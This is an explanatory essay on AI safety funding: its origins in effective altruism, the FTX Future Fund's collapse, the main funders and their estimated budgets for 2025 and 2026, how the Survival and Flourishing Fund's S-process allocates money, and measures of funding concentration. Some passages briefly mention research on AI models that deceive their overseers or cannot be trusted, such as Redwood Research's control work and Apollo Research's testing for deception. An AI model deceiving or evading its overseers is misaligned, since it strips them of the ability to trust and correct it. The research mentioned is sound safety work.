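# Funding for AI safety: who gives, how concentrated the money is, and whether to give now or later

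## How AI safety came to depend on a few donors

AI safety is work meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Technical researchers try to make models do what their users intend, understand how models work internally, or test them for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, such as by drafting rules and advising governments. The field also includes protecting powerful models from theft and training people for all of these jobs. AI companies pay their safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. Outside the companies, most people in the field work for nonprofits, in university groups or on their own, and depend on grants and donations.

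AI safety groups can rarely sell their work, mostly because it has no clear buyer. If a researcher finds a way to keep AI systems under control, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing and people not yet born. A company that neglects safety bears only a small part of the harm it might cause, so it will pay less for safety than safety is worth to the world. Firms can sell security testing, and investors have backed some safety start-ups, but a study of whether future models might deceive their overseers has no obvious customer, and a group that campaigns for regulation of AI companies can hardly ask those companies to fund it. Governments were also late to fund the field. The US National Science Foundation, the main American funder of computer science, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from a private philanthropy.

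So AI safety projects usually get their income from grants. An applicant describes the project, who will do it and what it will cost. A grantmaker, a person who finds, examines and recommends projects for a funder, reads the proposal, asks questions, talks to people who know the applicant's work and estimates what the project would achieve per dollar. If the estimate meets the funder's funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar it will accept, the funder agrees to pay. Someone then checks that the recipient can lawfully take charitable money. The grant lasts one or more years, and near its end the recipient reports on the work and asks for a renewal, which the funder can refuse.

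Grant renewals matter because salaries are a large part of a team's costs. A team whose main donor declines to renew has to find a replacement quickly or let people go. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of the field's budgets, warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018 because several academic grants would run out in the same year.

### Effective altruism and the first grants

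Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its founding question was how to spend money well, according to *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) by 80,000 Hours, a charity in the movement that gives career advice. The movement's most distinctive career was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the pay. Members compared causes by how much was at stake, how few people were working on them and how far extra effort would help. AI risk looked like a strong cause on the first two counts, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would also deprive all later generations of their lives, and hardly anyone was working on the problem in the early 2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a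 wide audience in 2014.

The argument persuaded the movement's leaders more than its members. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 18 of 28 leaders rated the long-term future fund the most cost-effective of four, and one chose the global development fund. A year earlier, 41% of 1,450 members had named poverty as their top priority. 80,000 Hours acknowledged possible bad reasons for the gap, including that people who see themselves as intellectual leaders may have an incentive to believe counterintuitive things.

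It also persuaded a handful of very rich people, which mattered more for funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, intend to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Their foundation, Good Ventures, joined with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which studies where money would do the most good and recommends grants. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, became the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million to the same round, its first funding for AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy estimated that the remaining good proposals needed that amount.

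In 2014 the field was tiny, and almost all of its work took place at two organisations, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

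The OpenAI grant alone was nearly three times what the whole field was expected to spend that year, which is possible because the two figures are counted differently. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counts money when the work happens, and for a company or laboratory it includes only the researchers' time on safety. A tally of grants counts the whole of a multi-year award in the year it is announced, regardless of how the recipient uses it. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) smoothed out yearly variation by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, then added a guess for other donors. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave only a range for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives estimates for 2024 by funder.

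| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups working explicitly on risk from superintelligent machines (*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*) |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same, with a rough figure for company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast on the same basis, "a very loose guess" |
| 2019 | $40 million | Giving by donors tied to effective altruism (80,000 Hours) |
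| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk (Ord) |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants only |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants only (*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*) |

The definition changes three or four times down that column, so the figures can't be read as a growth curve. Funding did grow, though. In 2023 one funder gave about 26 times what the entire field had spent in 2014. The $40 million that went to AI in 2019 was still only about a tenth of the $416 million that 80,000 Hours counted across all of effective altruism's causes that year.

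### Talent or money

For most of this period, the common view inside effective altruism was that a lack of money was a smaller problem than a lack of talent. *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two imaginary organisations of ten people each. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire and found nobody suitable. The funding-constrained one has under $1 million, can only just cover its costs and has had to pass over several good applicants. 80,000 Hours offered a stricter definition in 2015. It said a cause is short of a kind of talent if one more paid worker of that kind would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. A rough test is to ask leaders how much money they would give up for a hire.

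AI safety was one of its leading examples. Two research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had raised large grants but might not be able to fill the posts. Several wealthy people, including billionaires, wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. 80,000 Hours argued that higher pay would do little in the near term, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research.

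The 37 respondents to the 2018 survey rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for shortage of talent and 1.5 out of 4 for shortage of funding. They would typically give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right junior person three years earlier, and over a million for a senior one. In its review of that year, 80,000 Hours (2018) also concluded that its priority areas, including AI, were shorter of talent than of funding.

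The survey results deserve some weight, but less than they got. Only a minority of respondents worked on AI, and 80,000 Hours warned that many had answered quickly and on instinct. The survey also went only to people who ran or worked at functioning organisations, which funders had already backed. People who had failed to raise money for a new AI safety group had no organisation to represent, so they weren't asked whether money was short.

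Critics inside the movement disputed the slogan on several grounds. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that the gaps differ so much between causes that a verdict on the whole movement is useless. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, 80,000 Hours conceded that causes usually lack specific skills rather than "talent" in general. The shortage of specific skills explains much of why employers complained that they could find nobody while capable graduates complained that nobody would hire them. *EA is vetting constrained*, from 2019, argued that the bottleneck was vetting, because the movement had money and able people but too few grantmakers to examine the projects that would have joined the two.

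Then the stock market and cryptocurrency boomed. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), the charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism and described a "funding overhang". He illustrated it with numbers he called semi-made-up. In his example, there were $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors employed 30% of the people at $100,000 each. Wages came to $75 million a year, while the capital could yield $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving a surplus of $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, wages rose to $225 million a year and income to $1 billion, so the surplus grew to $775 million.

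Of the $46 billion, $22.5 billion belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. Even if FTX became worthless, his illustration would still show a surplus of about $445 million a year with $16.5 billion taken out of the $50 billion. But he was measuring what donors owned. Organisations depend on what donors give, so a research group can be short of money even when its donors are rich. Todd put giving at about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total, with some 60% of it coming through Open Philanthropy.

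The case was even weaker for AI. 80,000 Hours valued each committed person's year of work at $100,000, which gave AI $43 million of labour, compared with $40 million of funding. It called the area "balanced", and added that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, was effective altruism's best-known case of earning to give. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund (2022) to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was among its interests. Nick Beckstead ran it with a small staff. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give $1 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had given around $260 million a year across all its causes in the late 2010s.

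The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. Staff found some projects themselves, and an open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. The fund's new method was regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people, known as regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to grant on their own judgement. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. By June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, though more than half of the regrantors had made none.

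The fund's grantmaking came close to testing the old question of whether money or talent was scarcer, and the result mostly favours talent. The fund had money to give on an unheard-of scale and hoped that technology founders from outside the movement would propose new projects, but few did. Most of the applications that interested it came from people already working in these areas or already in effective altruism. The fund had more success helping individuals move into new work. It made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, from $1,450 to $175,000, and over 20 small ones for students' summer projects, mainly in AI safety. One law graduate with an offer from a law firm went into biosecurity policy instead after the fund approved his grant within 24 hours.

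In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. How much the fund paid out is unclear. *Future Fund*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, lists about $100 million in grants, less than the fund's own count in June. A later tally includes about $32 million in AI safety grants up to August, some of which may never have reached the recipients.

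Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money. American bankruptcy law lets those who wind up a failed company reclaim, or "claw back", some of what it paid out before it filed for bankruptcy. For payments on ordinary debts, the period covered is the 90 days before the filing, which in this case went back to mid-August. For fraudulent transfers, and for gifts from a company that was already insolvent, it is two years, longer than the Future Fund had existed. Many recipients of late grants had to return them. A researcher who had spent a grant on rent could end up owing money to FTX's creditors.

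The people hurt worst had changed careers because the money was available. Some had left well-paid jobs, in a few cases jobs that had funded their own donations, to start AI safety organisations or retrain as researchers. Nobody seems to have counted them, though a later guess was "maybe hundreds". Across the field, funding fell back to about its pre-FTX level while the number of people seeking it had grown. The remaining funders could be more selective, so projects that would have won support in the spring of 2022 could not get it a year later, even though they were just as good.

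The collapse also wiped out what 80,000 Hours had counted in 2021 as the second-largest fortune committed to effective altruism, after Moskovitz and Tuna's. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13.2 million to AI safety, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave about $4 million. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, nearly four-fifths of the three funders' total. The Long-Term Future Fund was only partly a separate source, because Open Philanthropy had provided about 40% of its income in 2022. So when Good Ventures withdrew from some kinds of work around 2024, the groups affected had few other places to apply.

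## Who funds AI safety in 2026, and how concentrated the money is

AI safety groups can apply to more funders in 2026 than in 2024, but one funder still supplies more than half of the money. The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors publicly fund charitable projects, and it lists itself among the smaller funders. Few funders publish a budget, so most of the 2026 figures are estimates, plans or targets.

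| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own statement that it is on track to commit more than this |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess; in June it was finalising grants worth over $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its upper limit for all causes, including some outside AI |
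| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A plan; it had mobilised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, which may still change |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for a first round with no published results |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | Private communication; Manifund's grants database has $25M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An estimate |
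| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Grants up to 1 November, extrapolated to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | A pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | $7.05M up to 1 November, extrapolated to December |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly what the Long-Term Future Fund had left when it closed in August |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

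Longview advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also works on animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and none of those donors are major AI companies or their employees. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has about one employee and uses money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. BlueDot trains people for the field and began making grants at scale only in 2026. The investor Jan Beckers funds GTR, the grant programme of a Berlin foundation.

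The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, close to Manifund's figure of $35 million. But only about $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to biosecurity and other causes, such as fertility and longevity. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which the fund's donor pays only if other people give to the same group.

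The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to give at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its AI programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of young users and the safety of models, so only part of any $250 million it spends would go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

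### What Coefficient Giving counts

The biggest number in the table is also one of the better supported. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

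Totals from Coefficient Giving's public grants database can be higher or lower than these figures. For 2025, Manifund added up two funds in the database, $324.3 million for AI and $85.0 million for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The sum is the $409 million in the table, which is more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports, probably because the two funds and the three kinds of work don't cover the same grants. The earlier count of $63.6 million for 2024 covered only AI safety grants, so the choice of which grants to count can more than halve the total.

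The database's total for 2026 is far too low. By the autumn it showed about $287 million from the same two funds, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. It omitted Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Coefficient Giving also changes old entries. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October, presumably because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

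Both sources also count multi-year commitments in full, which is a reason not to read the total as the field's annual budget. The Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the average length of commitments made in 2026, but if it were two years, a billion dollars of commitments would pay for about $500 million of work a year.

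### Staff investigations and advice

At Coefficient Giving, paid specialists find most of the grants through their own research. One of them investigates a proposal and recommends a sum, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving has 119 staff who work on grants, and 43 of them are on AI teams.

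Coefficient Giving also accepts applications through a few open calls. One is for training and events, and in September it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It also invests in some for-profit companies. By default it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

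Longview advises large donors and runs private pooled funds. Donors who give at least $1 million a year can get a giving strategy and recommendations for particular grants, and they decide whether to follow them. Donors who give over $100,000 can pay into a pooled fund, and Longview's staff choose the grants. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Most of the money Longview moves goes through recommendations, so the $200 million in the table is mainly money that donors gave on Longview's advice.

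### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the job to part-time outsiders, whom it calls recommenders. Its procedure is the S-process, with S for "simulation". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A round works like this:

1. Applicants fill in a form that also requests a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of about 40 people who each hold a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who get one.
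2. The funder agrees on the recommenders. There were twelve in 2025: six for the main track and three each for two special tracks, one on fairness and one on freedom.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value falls as the applicant gets more. The recommenders then discuss the applicants and redraw their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them controls.
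5. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender's next slice of money goes to the applicant whose next slice that recommender values most, counting what everyone has already given.
6. The funder can adjust the result and has the final say.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each control $300,000 and give it out in slices of $100,000. Three groups have applied. The made-up numbers below show how much good each recommender thinks a group's first, second and third slice would do.

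| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 |
| Policy group | 5, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Training course | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 5, 2 |

Ana goes first and funds the lab's first slice, which she values at 10. Ben funds the course's first slice, which he values at 9. Ana then funds the lab's second slice, her best remaining option at 6. Ben would have valued the lab's first slice at 7, but Ana has already funded it, so he funds the course's second slice, which he values at 5. Ana then gives to the policy group, which she values at 5, and Ben funds the course's last slice, which he values at 2. The course ends up with $300,000, the lab with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

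The course does best even though Ana thinks little of it. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender is enough for a group to get funded, and only the funder has a veto. If the algorithm had averaged the two sets of values and spent the $600,000 on the best slices, each group would have received $200,000. The fund mixes the two approaches by adding a simulated recommender whose values are the average of everyone's.

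The 2025 results show the difference this makes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the freedom track and none from the simulated average. FAR.AI, a technical research group with wider support, got $676,000 of its $919,000 recommendation from the average.

A recommender can also gain by misreporting. If Ana pretends that the lab's slices are worth only 3, 2.5 and 2, she spends her first two turns on the policy group, and Ben pays for the lab's first slice because he likes it too. Each group then gets $200,000. The outcome's value rises from 25 to 29 by Ana's true values and falls from 28 to 27 by Ben's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. That seems right as long as recommenders look closely at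 one another's curves, but less so when they are short of time. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, says that as a recommender he had no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also set up a committee in 2024 that makes grants without applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. After the 2025 round, it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for donors willing to go beyond what Tallinn had paid for.

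### Lightcone Commons and fast small grants

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, opens the S-process to many donors. Any nonprofit, company or individual can apply by answering four questions. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, says that anyone giving away at least $100,000 in 2026 could join as a funder. Funders can follow whichever evaluators they trust, bring their own, or pay for projects directly, and those who like the same project split the cost. The platform takes 3% on top of the grants and the evaluators get 2%, which together would come to about $2.25 million on a $45 million round.

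Mowshowitz expected that first round to make about $20 million in grants, and by November the forecast had risen to $45 million. One grantee has announced a $275,000 grant, but Lightcone Commons has not published any results, so outsiders can't yet check whether its choices differ from the older fund's.

Speed matters more for small grants. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who can fund a public proposal within days. BlueDot gives up to $20,000 per project. Its application takes 15 minutes, and it decides in five days on average. By 1 November it had made 1,181 of these rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 career grants, averaging about $59,000. Together they totaled $9.15 million, about one-seventeenth the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

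Which funder matters most depends on the applicant. A researcher who needs a few thousand dollars for computing is more likely to get it from BlueDot than from Coefficient Giving, which made 232 grants from its two funds in 2025. But BlueDot isn't independent of Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million over three years. In September, Coefficient Giving also transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

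### Measuring the concentration

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the listed funding in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Its 2026 share is 62% if we exclude the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain $250 million.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which takes every funder's share into account. It is the sum of the squares of the funders' percentage shares, so a field with one funder scores 10,000 and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's 72.2% share adds about 5,218, Longview's adds 112, and the other six funders with recorded giving add 78 between them, for a total of about 5,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score.

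| What the calculation counts | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by fund | 72% | 5,400 | 1.8 |
| 2026, by fund | 54% | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 2026, by fund, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| 2026, by fund, with lower figures for four funders | 64% | 4,300 | 2.3 |
| 2026, by original donor | 56% | 3,500 | 2.9 |

Every version of the calculation comes out far above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated. The threshold has no legal or economic force here, because funding isn't a market in which a dominant seller can raise prices.

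The fall in Coefficient Giving's share between 2025 and 2026 is less certain than the share's overall level. Coefficient Giving says its $1 billion is a minimum, while several of the smaller funders' figures are goals. The fourth row of the table uses sums with firmer support: $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $75 million for Longview (what it directed to all causes in 2025), $60 million for Astralis and $25 million for AISTOF. These put Coefficient Giving's 2026 share at 64%, which removes more than half of the apparent fall from 72%. The 2025 share changes less when different figures are used. It would still be 70% with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million and only the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Including Astralis's 2025 grants, which are missing, would lower it a little further.

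Double counting, where the same money passes through two funders, matters less. BlueDot makes grants with money from Coefficient Giving, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money went into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would total about $17 million, less than 1% of the 2026 figure.

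Counting funds also hides the overlap between their donors. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have plenty left to give. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own in late 2025, and Good Ventures had roughly another $10 billion. In 2026 Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, supplying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended. Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million, about as much as the $34.33 million he had supplied alone a year earlier, so the round's growth came entirely from Moskovitz.

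The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as funders of a round in the second half of 2023, so Manifund isn't quite right to describe this as the fund's first round with more than one funder. But the institute is a separate source of money, whereas Moskovitz was already the field's largest donor.

The table's last row counts Moskovitz's $29 million, and about $5 million that he planned to give through Lightcone Commons, together with Coefficient Giving's money. It also combines Tallinn's gifts to the two funds. Moskovitz and Tuna then account for 56% of the money, only two percentage points more than Coefficient Giving alone. The row overstates their share by including money that other donors give through Coefficient Giving. It may also leave out some of Moskovitz's money, because the donors listed at Lightcone Commons' launch had offered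 only about $24 million of the $45 million it now expects. If he had supplied all the rest, his and Tuna's share would rise by about one point.

The correction is small as a percentage but matters a lot to groups that want an alternative to Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the best-known place to go after a refusal, and in 2026 nearly half of its main round came from Moskovitz's fortune, which also funds Coefficient Giving. Different people evaluate the applications, so a recommender can still back a group that Coefficient Giving's staff turned down, but a change in Moskovitz's finances or interests would affect both funders. Tallinn's wealth isn't wholly separate from Moskovitz's either. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) calls Tallinn one of the largest shareholders of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz also invested early.

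An organisation can list many supporters and still have the same dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for 2025 and describes their variety as a source of independence. It doesn't give the amount from each, but some of the contributions can't have been large. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 was about 3% of the total, and most of that was a matching pledge. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme paid about $370,000 per project on average. Coefficient Giving, listed first, probably supplied a large part of the money. Another of the five, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was itself started with Coefficient Giving's money.

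### Governments and companies

Governments now pay for more of this research, often jointly with other funders. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, with backers including Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the defence department's research agency, run AI Forge, which is open only to US universities and funds work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Awards in its second cycle are about $1.5 million for one year. These sums exclude what government institutes spend on their own staff and testing, which may well be larger. The money these programmes offer outside researchers is still small compared with Coefficient Giving's commitments.

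Companies have given outside groups even less, at least in cash. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023, with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund totaled a little over $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Its latest 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared more than $5 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body. The Forum will use what remains for narrow projects on urgent problems. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September.

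Nvidia's offer is much larger but consists of computing, not cash. In October it committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is worth about $50 million a year to groups that need a lot of computing, but it can't cover salaries. The valuation also depends on the price Nvidia sets for its own product.

AI companies could be spending more on their own safety teams than all of this, but there is no reliable public total. For example, a company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, as much as Astralis hopes to move in 2026. Even a good estimate would be hard to compare with philanthropy, because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so companies have a reason to be generous in what they count as safety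 spending.

### China

Independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250–600 million a year. Manifund lists $566 million for 2025, which is within that range, but expects $1.85 billion for 2026, so the gap between China and the West is probably wider than ChinaTalk suggests.

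China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable AI safety field. But a 2016 law puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly keep to causes the government already approves of, such as education and health. This leaves little room for individual donors to act on unusual convictions, as the donors who built the Western field did. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, while charities in the United States received $557 billion.

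Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A second law, also from 2016, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the supervision of the public-security authorities. In the years after it took effect, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their income from abroad to raising 80–90% of it at home. ChinaTalk concludes that Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for AI safety.

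The Chinese state therefore pays for most of the country's AI safety work. The largest institutions doing this work, such as Shanghai AI Lab, also have other missions, including building more capable models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes launched in 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. Some of the research is substantial, and Shanghai AI Lab alone accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese work on frontier AI safety. But a graduate who wants to spend years on a question the government doesn't yet care about can turn to almost no one for funding.

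## The view that money is short and donors should give now

Western AI safety groups have more potential funders than Chinese groups do, but by the end of 2024 many had lost access to the largest, Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several kinds of work. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2025) argued that this gave other donors an unusual opportunity. He wrote that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and that funding did not seem to have kept pace. Three years earlier, he had described a funding overhang. He first published the new argument in December 2024, after serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and seeing which applicants were left short of money.

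### The gaps Good Ventures left

According to Todd's list, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network around the online forum LessWrong that includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had also stopped funding work on questions that will remain even if AI systems do what their makers intend, such as whether digital minds can have experiences and how to regulate explosive economic growth.

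Other work received only part of the money it could use. Todd thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was underfunding technical nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. Foundations can't give to political campaigns.

Todd guessed that many organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. A think tank that Good Ventures wouldn't fund therefore had to promise up to three times as much good per dollar as a similar one that it would fund. If that is right, the think tanks that narrowly missed funding were better value than the weakest grants Good Ventures was still making.

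The fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, above the $5–15 million it had planned, but Todd still saw gaps. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also got $250,000, though its budget was in the millions. He also saw a role for small donors because Open Philanthropy could easily miss a new group that needed less than $250,000 or needed money quickly. A private donor could pay for the group's first steps, and Open Philanthropy could then fund its expansion.

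These are one recommender's judgements after one funding round. Almost any nonprofit would like a larger budget, so a list of shortfalls is weak evidence that money is short. The estimate of the funding bar is better evidence because it compares what different groups had to offer to get the same amount of funding.

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, disputed one of the gaps. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-center policy groups working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that seemed good enough. He and Todd could both be right, because Todd was describing what Good Ventures would pay for and Muehlhauser was counting all the donors his organisation advises. If Muehlhauser is right, a donor who sets aside $5 million for conservative think tanks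 may find nothing good to spend it on.

### How an outside gift can beat Good Ventures' last dollar

Open Philanthropy made a bolder claim in October 2025, a few weeks before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) states that the organization could typically recommend gifts to outside donors that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. This seems odd at first, because an adviser with billions of dollars behind it should already have taken the best opportunities.

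"Marginal" means that the comparison is with the last dollar Good Ventures gives, which goes to the weakest grant it still makes. Its average grant may be much better. For example, a conservative policy group might do three times as much good per dollar as that weakest grant but not be a good fit for Good Ventures. An outside donor who funds the group would then do three times as much good with each dollar as Good Ventures does with its last one.

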